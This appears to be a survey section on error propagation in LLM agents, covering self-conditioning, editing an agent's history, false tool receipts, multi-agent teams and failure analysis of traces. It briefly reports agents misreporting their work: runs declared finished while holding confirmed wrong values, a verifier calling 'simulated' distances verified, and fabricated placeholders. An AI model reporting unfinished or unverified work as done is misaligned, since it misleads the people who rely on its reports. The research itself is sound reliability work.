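The evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They note that the correctness of a step in such tasks is often a matter of judgement. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes by agents that wrote software or operated computers. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new, compared with 39% in the last third, and the rest followed from earlier errors. This pattern alone does not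 establish self-conditioning, because it would also appear if later steps worked properly on wrong inputs.

### Reasoning, short windows and self-checks

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. The models also reasoned about each turn without referring to their earlier totals, which they could do because the history still contained all the words from earlier turns.

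Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still got worse when their history contained errors. This happened with Gemma 3 models even when the history included step-by-step reasoning for each earlier answer. This test is less clean than the others, because the reasoning in an artificial history has to be made up along with the answers.

Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the harness kept only the most recent turns, and the shorter the window, the better it did. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. An agent that must obey a restriction in the first message would lose that restriction once the message left the window. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting a long task into isolated steps improved reliability more than shortening the history did. Its own method still keeps some nearby context so that the model can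 correct errors.

Asking the models to check themselves did not solve the problem. The prompt told them to verify their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before handling the new word. Gemma 3 models improved in early turns, but their longer answers filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly.

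Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These scores are now out of date, and they measure long calculations within a single answer, not how well a model resists errors in its history.

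### A wrong value that nobody corrects

While self-conditioning concerns new mistakes, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied how a single old mistake persists. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each answer had to include the number of records so far, so the model only had to add one to its previous count. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong.

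Serval then changed one of the model's own answers, at around step 100, to make the count 10 too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number without correcting it. Each later addition was right, so a measure like turn accuracy would have shown no errors after the change. When a line with the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

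The count was also easy to disrupt. In another test, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, and the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. It never went wrong when a reminder of the true count followed each block. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, 19 runs failed.

A single reminder, given right after the first error, was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the correct count, 4 recovered but later went wrong again, and 4 recovered and stayed correct to the end. In the other 2, the recovery was very brief or came too late to judge.

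The reminders came from a program that had the true count, and a working system would need some way to get that count. Serval also tested only one small model on this question, with a very simple count. Adding one is much easier than the lookup and addition in the running-sum task, which may be why the count stayed so accurate when nothing disturbed it.

### Deleting a failed attempt

If mistakes in an agent's history cause more mistakes, deleting them before retrying should help. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a simple model of the benefit. If each of *T* tool calls fails with probability *ε*₀ when the history is clean, a run succeeds with probability (1 − *ε*₀)*ᵀ*. If a failed attempt stays in the history, the probability of failure per call rises to *ε*₁. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, cites a fit of this model to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs,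 in which *ε*₁ was 7.1 times *ε*₀. At that ratio, if *ε*₀ were 1%, ten calls would all succeed about 90% of the time with a clean history and about 48% of the time with a failed attempt left in it.

Gumaan's own experiments show that deleting the failure can backfire. They used six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a call *a* that has just failed, Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

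*G* = ln P(*a* | history before the attempt) − ln P(*a* | history including the failure)

*G* was negative for all six models, meaning that recording the failure made them more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. The text of the call mattered much more than the error message, since 83% of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the message.

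Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work on 24 simulated office tasks under different harnesses.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat calls | 24% | 58% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
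| Keep both but prevent the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deletion did so badly because it restored the input that had produced the failed call. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the same input led to the same call. Random sampling would weaken this effect. Trimming avoided this problem in the running-sum task because each turn brought a new word.

Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. Only the instruction not to repeat calls clearly raised success, although it had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not know why. The models are also far smaller than those in most working agents, and within a model family, the larger models were less prone to repeat a failed call. A study of programs that decide when to restart an agent, *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), also found that a fresh context changed how runs failed without making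 more of them succeed.

#### What a clean-up can remove

Trimming can also remove material that the agent needs. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, calculate MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The calculation took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four numbers exactly from one call to the next. With the main provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of the codes (62%) were correct. If errors were independent, that rate would require about 99.75% accuracy per call. The rate excludes another 71 runs that produced no code, some of them development runs that the researchers had aborted.

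Success collapsed when the harness left the model's earlier reasoning out of the history. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages did not help, so the model seems to depend on its reasoning being in its usual place. The Qwen3 reasoning models did well on the running sum without their earlier reasoning, but their training had prepared them for this. Even so, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning raised Qwen3 models' scores by about 2% to 5% on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark.

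Whether it is better to keep or remove a model's earlier messages also depends on the task. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, tested models both ways. In one type of task, keeping the messages helped the models respect restrictions that were easy to overlook. In another, removing them reduced drift that came from the models' own statements.

### When the world also holds the error

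In the running-sum task, a wrong total existed only in the history. An agent with tools can also leave errors in files, databases and other people's inboxes. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone corrects such an agent's history but leaves the external error in place.

Pakhomov and colleagues distinguish the record from the world. The record is everything the agent can read about the run, including the task, its past actions and reasoning, and the receipts, which are the responses it got after each action. The world is the state its actions produced, such as the rows in a database. A frozen state is a stored copy of both from the middle of a task. They restored each frozen state many times, changed the record or the world, and let a model continue.

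#### Four records of the same error

The first set of tests used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills empty slots in a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 frozen states in which an agent had put a wrong item into a slot and received confirmation that the item was set. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every state with four versions of the record, for up to 24 steps per run. Every run started with the wrong item in the grid. Recovery is the share of the next three unfinished slots (two if only two were left) that held the right item at the end. The slot with the error counted as unfinished and was among the scored slots in 272 of the 319 states.

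| Record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right item | 43.7% |
| Unedited, with a neutral note at the end | 50.6% |
| Unedited, with a truthful note about the error and the right item | 65.8% |

Adding a neutral note made no clear difference. The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points compared with the neutral note, while rewriting the record lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with leaving it alone. The two effects differ by 21.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.2 to 25.1.

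Both edits showed the model the right item, so the rewritten record should have helped if the model were copying it. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that the model instead uses the record to see what work remains, and does not go back to a slot that the record shows as done. This fits the loss at the rewritten slot, but that slot accounts for only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost. The other 4.1 come from slots that the edit did not change, and the researchers have no explanation for them.

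The truthful note's benefit was also mostly local, with 11.6 of the 15.2 points coming from the slot it named. The benefit also depended on the note giving the right item. In a separate set of runs, a note that only identified the error had no clear effect, while a note that gave only the right item gained 11.7 points over the unedited record. A real harness may detect an error without having the right value.

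Another set of runs on the same states varied the world as well. Rewriting the record lowered recovery by 5.5 points when the error was still in the grid. When the researchers also repaired the grid, the average loss was 1.6 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 still lost 5.5 points in the repaired world, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change, so the state of the world explains only part of the harm from rewriting.

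The comparison has other weaknesses. The truthful note came as a message from the user and left the wrong item visible, while the rewritten record presented the right item as the agent's own action. The experiment had no false note and no truthful rewriting, so it can't separate the effect of whether a statement is true from the effect of who appears to make it. Most continuations ran out of steps, but this probably did not create the gap, which was already 26 points after six steps, when nearly all of them were still running.

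The frozen states came from 1,350 runs. Agents declared 1,074 of these runs finished, but in 393 of those (37%) the grid contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set.

#### True and false receipts

The second set of tests used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps that agents control by writing code. Pakhomov and colleagues froze 65 tasks just after the agent's first successful change to a database. They put either a success or a failure receipt in the record, and restored the database either with or without the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from all four combinations, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows the share of whole tasks completed.

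| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure receipt | 45.4% | 38.5% |

In both worlds, the agent did better with the true receipt. A false success receipt lowered performance by 16.9 points, because the agent could go on without a change that the task needed. A false failure receipt lowered it by 10.4 points, partly because the agent tried to make the change again. In the 40 tasks where the change added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs with the false failure receipt, compared with 4% with the true success receipt.

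The agents must often have noticed the state of the database, because with a success receipt they resent the original request in 53% of runs when the change was missing but in only 10% when it was present. Even so, a false receipt still affected what they did.

Six more models continued from the same frozen states. Across all eight models, the benefit of a success receipt over a failure receipt was greater when the change was present. This difference was statistically significant at the 95% level for every model except GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that repeated the request in more than half of its runs in every condition.

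These results depend partly on the wording of the receipts. The failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's normal response, such as "Draft created." Receipts with matched content might show a smaller effect. The mismatch was also artificial, since all 72 successful changes in the original AppWorld runs had taken effect. The experiment measures the harm from a false receipt but not how often one occurs.

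### Why the two studies are compatible

Sinha and colleagues found that models do better with a corrected history, and Pakhomov and colleagues found that they can do worse. In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the history, so correcting it removes the error and the next addition starts from the right value. In AgentCE-Bench, the same kind of edit leaves the wrong item in the grid and removes the evidence that it is there.

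The two problems may need different remedies. Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 tests, but it does not protect an agent from a false account of the world, because the agent can reason correctly from a false receipt and still skip the remaining work. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning in AppWorld, and when the change was missing, it completed 40.8% of tasks with the false success receipt and 66.9% with the true failure receipt.

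### Consequences for software that edits histories

Harnesses edit histories when they compact a long conversation, repair a failed step or prepare a handoff to another agent. Before a harness removes an error from the history, it should check whether the error is still present in the world. If it is, it is safer to repair the world before cleaning the history. If the world can't be repaired, the harness should keep the error in the history and add a note describing what is wrong, the current state and, if known, the correct value.

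Summaries are particularly risky because they tend to describe attempts as results. A summary that changes "tried to send" to "sent" has the same form as the rewritten records in AgentCE-Bench. Ordinary code can reduce this risk by reading the current state from the database or file and writing it into the summary, so the model does not have to reconstruct it from its own messages. Serval's results suggest repeating important values at every step instead of giving them once. In Serval's test, the reminder added only about 16 tokens to a prompt of more than 6,600.

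When a failed call changed nothing, a short description of the failure is a reasonable compromise between keeping the call's full text and deleting it. Gumaan's results support using such descriptions to prevent loops, but not yet to complete more tasks.

Nobody has shown how well a complete policy of this kind would work. Pakhomov and colleagues made one edit at a time, changing an action or receipt or adding a note, while a real summary changes many entries at once. They propose testing software that summarises or repairs an agent's history before deploying it. A developer would restore the same frozen state with the original history and with the edited one, let the agent continue from both, and compare how many tasks it completes.

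## Teams of agents: whether an orchestrator contains errors

When an orchestrator delegates part of a task, it usually receives a short report instead of the full record of the work. It may catch an error by comparing the report with others, or it may pass the error on to the whole team.

### A research team at work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the team of agents behind the Research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory in case the conversation outgrows the context window. It then starts sub-agents in parallel, typically three to five, and sends each a description of its task. Each sub-agent searches in its own context window, judges what it finds and returns condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and either starts more sub-agents or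 writes the report. Finally, a citation agent matches the report's claims to the source documents.

A wrong finding can enter whenever one agent hands work to another. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent sent sub-agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent waits for a whole batch of sub-agents to finish, so it can't redirect one that has misread its task. Anthropic now has the lead agent specify each task's objective, output format, suitable tools and sources, and limits.

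Human testers noticed that sub-agents also preferred content farms, which rank high in search results, to academic papers and other authoritative pages. The citation agent offers limited protection against this, because a false claim copied accurately from a bad page still gets a correct citation. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped, but does not say how many wrong findings reach the final report.

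On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. The team may have scored higher because it did more work, so the result doesn't establish that the lead agent stops errors from spreading. Anthropic found that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams used about 15 times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

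### Five architectures on the same tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of a team's structure from that of its budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every architecture the same tools and task prompts. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, command-line tasks and planning in Minecraft.

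- **Single agent:** one agent does the whole task in one loop and keeps the full history.
- **Independent:** three agents work without seeing one another's output, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator gives work to three sub-agents for up to five rounds, cross-checks their reports and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** three agents challenge one another's answers over three rounds of debate and then settle on a consensus.
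- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the sub-agents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

Kim and colleagues report matching the architectures at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the match seems to have been incomplete. Although the single agent and the centralised team solved almost the same share of tasks, the single agent achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and the team 21.5. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, which makes its near tie with the single agent less favourable to the team than it looks.

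#### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These factors come from an analysis of tokens in the traces, and they estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination. They do not count wrong answers. For that, Kim and colleagues define a second measure, which divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's. With their success rates, it gives

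Independent: (1 − 0.370) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 ÷ 0.534 ≈ 1.18

Centralised: (1 − 0.463) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 0.537 ÷ 0.534 ≈ 1.01

| Architecture | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Factor from traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

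Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent. A 17-fold increase would have been impossible, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks, and failing every task would be only 1.87 times that rate. The success rates also match the averages for four of the six benchmarks, excluding software repair and command-line tasks. Weighting all six equally gives failure ratios, relative to a single agent, of about 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for centralised teams.

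The trace factor did not predict performance well. In a regression that also included measures such as efficiency and the number of extra turns, its main effect was not significant (p = 0.658). Its interaction with single-agent success was significant (p = 0.022), which suggests more harm on tasks that one agent handles well, but not after the paper's correction for testing many effects at once. The factor also varied little in the regression, since each architecture has one fixed value for all models and benchmarks.

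It is also unclear what the factor measures for independent agents. They have the highest factor, even though they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them.

A count of mistakes by type gives better evidence that an orchestrator contains errors. Centralised teams lost track of earlier information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for independent agents. They also contradicted themselves less often. But they had coordination failures at a rate of 1.8%, and hybrid teams had them at 12.4%. On average, fewer mistakes of these kinds did not lead to more completed tasks.

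#### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

The averages combine very different results. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with a team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
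| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In absolute terms, the centralised team raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents lowered success on planning from 56.8% to 17.0%. The financial questions split easily into parts that sub-agents could study without waiting for each other, such as company filings, regulatory news and the effects on operations.

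The planning tasks had no such parts. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

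Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. The regression term that tests it directly is no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis treats results from the same benchmark as related. A single agent also scored well below the threshold on command-line tasks, yet the orchestrator still made results worse. The command-line and software repair benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so their individual results are noisy.

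Three newer models did better with an orchestrator on web research. Success rose from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The regression had predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but it was best for none. The regression had correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations held out from the original set.

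### Predicting how far an error will spread

A developer can't identify which agent to repair from a single factor for the whole architecture. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how each agent responds to an error and combine these measurements into a prediction for the whole team. Their model is called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

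They run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and keep everything else the same. Another model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues estimate two quantities for each agent:

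*x*ᵢₙ = *A f*

*x*ₒᵤₜ = *M x*ᵢₙ

Here *f* lists the differences in the planted material and in the outputs of earlier agents. *A* describes how much of each difference reaches the agent's input, and *M* describes how much of the input difference remains in its output. With four categories, *A* and *M* are matrices, so the model can represent a factual error that leads to an irrelevant answer. REPA applies these two steps to each agent in the order the agents run, and treats repeated runs of the same agent separately.

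An example with one category and made-up coefficients shows the calculation. A researcher passes its output to an analyst, and a writer reads both outputs. Suppose a planted error creates a difference of 1 in the researcher's input.

1. The researcher retains 0.8 of the difference, so its output differs by 0.8.
2. All of this reaches the analyst, which retains half, so its output differs by 0.4.
3. The writer's input takes up half of each earlier difference: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.
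4. The writer retains half of that, so the final report differs by 0.3.

The researcher contributes 0.2 of this 0.3 directly and 0.1 through the analyst. A check that halves the analyst's response reduces the final difference to 0.25. The same check on the researcher reduces it to 0.15, because it halves both contributions.

#### How well the predictions work

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared the predicted and measured strength of propagation under different conditions using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that related the planted error directly to the final output without modelling the agents in between.

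REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the direct regression. The rank correlation may also be somewhat too high, because the same observer scored both the measurements behind the predictions and the final results. In these runs the observer also received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to use it as evidence.

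Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when a planted error was in material that all the agents shared, but by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent's input. An orchestrator can compare one wrong report with several correct ones, but comparing reports helps little if every sub-agent has read the same false document.

#### Choosing which agent to help

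The agent whose output changes most may only be passing on damage from an earlier one. To find the source, Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, takes each agent's decline and subtracts the part attributable to earlier agents. When they disabled one agent, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest local change. In a related test, the faulty teams answered 17% of questions correctly. Restoring the original prompt of only the agent REPA selected raised this to about 31%, close to the undamaged teams' 32%.

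REPA can also guide where to add evidence. Giving retrieved documents to one selected agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Compared with giving the documents to every agent, this used 55% to 60% as many tokens, and accuracy was 2 points lower on one model, 4 points higher on another and clearly lower on the third. The questions contained no planted errors, so the gain shows that well-placed evidence improves answers in general, but not how well it stops an error from spreading.

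### One false notice in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted the agents that repeated the claim or relied on it, but not those that mentioned it to reject it. This rule avoids the scoring problem that Rodrigues found in the trip-planning study.

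In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. Some of these teams included agents assigned to review or test the work. In chains, the claim spread one agent at a time, while in teams where every agent could read all the messages, it had reached nearly all agents by the third message.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. If each teammate who holds the claim passes it on with probability *β* in a round, an agent that hears it from *k* teammates adopts it with probability

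1 − (1 − *β*)*ᵏ*

For teams with open communication, the best fit was *β* = 0.37, which means one teammate would persuade an agent 37% of the time and three would persuade it 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). The fitted chance that an agent would later drop the claim was 2.5% per round. The formula treats teammates as independent sources, but in these teams they were all repeating the same notice.

The effect of an orchestrator depended on where the claim started. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks with an orchestrator, giving the claim either to the orchestrator or to one of its workers.

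| Framework | Infection rate, claim starts with the orchestrator | Infection rate, claim starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The orchestrator stopped most worker errors from spreading, because they could reach other workers only through it. For the same reason, its own errors reached every worker. A developer who can run only a limited number of checks should therefore check the orchestrator's plan and instructions first.

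These infection rates are much more worrying than the loss of 2 to 4 points that Yu and colleagues measured when they altered one agent's input. Part of the difference is probably that the other agents in the question-answering tests still had correct material to work from, whereas agents can't easily contradict a notice about a data source without access to that source. Xie and colleagues also placed the notice in an agent's instructions, which models tend to follow.

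The way a false claim was presented also affected how often it reached the final output. In further tests, the claim was inserted as an ordinary message. When it was stated plainly, it reached the final output in at most 12% of runs in all but one setting. When it was presented as company policy, it did so in 85% to 100% of runs with five frameworks and in 32% to 52% with CrewAI.

#### Stopping a claim between agents

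One proposed remedy is a program that reads every message before it reaches the next agent. It splits the message into individual claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. For claims that the record can't settle, the developer chooses a policy. The most lenient forwards them with a warning, the middle one verifies those from influential agents, and the strictest verifies them all.

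In tests with three frameworks, the three policies kept the false claim out of the final output in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs. They used about 21,000, 31,000 and 58,000 tokens, respectively, per task completed without the claim. The strictest policy thus used nearly three times as many tokens per such task as the first, and its success rate was five percentage points higher. Asking agents to review their own messages kept the claim out in only 32% of runs.

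Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the program one at a time. When it could not block messages, the program contained the claim in 3.1% of runs, barely more than the 2.2% with no protection, and used almost five times as many tokens as an unprotected run. The end check in Singh and Pawar's financial chain had the same weakness.

Blocking can also keep tasks from being completed. AGrail, an existing safety filter that checks whole messages, kept the claim out of 79% of final outputs, but only 11% of tasks ended with a usable result. The claim-by-claim program completed 88% to 93% of tasks safely. It used a reference database that Xie and colleagues built for the tests, and a deployed system without one would have to leave more claims unresolved.

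### One agent or several

The day before Anthropic published its account, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, argued that agents should share context because every action carries unstated decisions. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an interview with Walden Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to a "game of telephone". In its example, a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one agent draws the background and another draws the bird, and each has to choose a style without knowing the other's choice. The two parts can clash even if each agent does its own part well.

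Checking each part separately would not find this kind of error, because the fault lies in how the parts combine. A single agent can avoid it because its history contains its earlier decisions. On software repair, Kim and colleagues found that all four kinds of team did between 2.1% and 14.9% worse than a single agent, which is consistent with Yan's argument.

Anthropic's position was closer to this than the titles suggest. It described teams as a poor fit when all agents need the same context or their tasks depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding tasks as an example. Its case for teams rests on research tasks that split into separate searches and produce more material than one context window can hold.

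Keeping everything in one history also has a drawback, since the running-sum experiments showed that a model's earlier mistakes can make new ones more likely. A separate agent with a clean context does not see those mistakes, but it may also miss an important restriction in the history. The choice therefore depends on whether the task needs the history or a clean context.

Cognition has since moved towards a compromise. According to *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), the company now runs teams in which other agents contribute ideas but only one thread of work makes changes, while teams in which several agents write in parallel are still little used. According to a summary on the blog gu-log, one such agent reviews code from a clean context and finds about two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The summary doesn't compare these results with those of a reviewer that has the full history.

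With a single writer, agents can no longer make conflicting changes at the same time, but a wrong report can still mislead that writer.

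## What happens after an error: failed runs and self-recovery

The three-state model of long runs showed how much recovery can matter, but its probabilities were only illustrative. Researchers have measured recovery in real agents, and their estimates range from no errors repaired to more than half. Much of the variation comes from which runs and errors they counted.

### Tracing 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a set of 184 failed attempts at questions that need web research or file handling. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected the set for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Two systems produced the 88 runs. In Magentic-One (29 runs), an orchestrator directs a web browsing agent, a file reader, a programmer and an agent that runs commands. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), a manager assembles a new team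 of named experts for each question. The other seven runs came from a collection by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who used such traces to build MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

Every Who&When run has a human label for its decisive error. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*′ be the same run with one agent's action at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake at step *t* is decisive if

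*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest gets the label. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. Language models did far worse. The best method Zhang and colleagues tried named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know where the wrong state first appeared, which can be earlier than the decisive step. They had a separate instance of Claude read each trace in full and complete a record with 38 fields, pointing to a specific step or line for each event. The main fields were:

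- the origin, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure;
- the carrier, such as a plan, a stored fact or a message, that took the wrong state from step to step;
- any evidence in the trace that contradicted the error before the failure, and what the agents did with it;
- who flagged a problem, what response followed, and whether it removed the wrong state;
- which checks could have seen the error and acted on it.

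In the Who&When runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the failing output came a median of 5.5 steps later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the team's understanding of the task, such as its plan, its list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of error origins and fabrications for 26%. In some of the fabrications, an agent passed a tool a placeholder, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" in place of a real key, and the tool reported success.

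The origin matched the human label in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. It came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or fact list already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step relied on, and later in 11. Most of the labels in those 11 runs marked a real error that the agents repaired before a different error caused the failure.

### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 32 of these runs, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but either never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

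An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and in 14 more an agent expressed doubt without any follow-up. There was a response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

Magentic-One can respond to an error without correcting its cause. Its orchestrator keeps a ledger of progress and can detect when the team is repeating itself. Suppose its list of facts includes the false belief that a price appears on a museum's home page. The browsing agent opens the page, finds nothing and tries again. The orchestrator detects the loop and writes a new plan to reach the home page through a search engine. Because the false belief is still on the list, the team soon returns to the same page. Wang and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. To break the loop, the orchestrator would have to treat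 the failed visits as evidence against the belief and delete or recheck it.

Restoring a saved state has a similar limitation. Returning the agent to just before the origin of the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again. In the other four, the wrong state had spread beyond what restoring one agent would reset. Even in the 35 runs, somebody would have had to locate the origin, and models are poor at a very similar task on the same traces.

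### Which checks might have worked

For each run, the annotating model listed every kind of control that could have detected the error and accessed the affected state, then chose the most direct one.

| Control | Could have caught the error | Most direct option |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model judge | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Written task contract, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| State check before acting on a belief | 43% | 17 |
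| Stall rule | 40% | 14 |
| Source recorded with each stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Permission rule | 32% | 3 |
| Test suite | 21% | 8 |
| Enforced rules for coordination between agents | 19% | 4 |
| Saved state | 1% | 0 |

Recording sources was most often the best fit because it deals with fabrications directly. If the harness stores only facts that have a source, an invented search result never gets into the fact list. A task contract is a fixed statement of the goal, the limits and the evidence needed, which later work can be checked against. It would have helped in CaptainAgent, where 20% of the failures began when the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted question.

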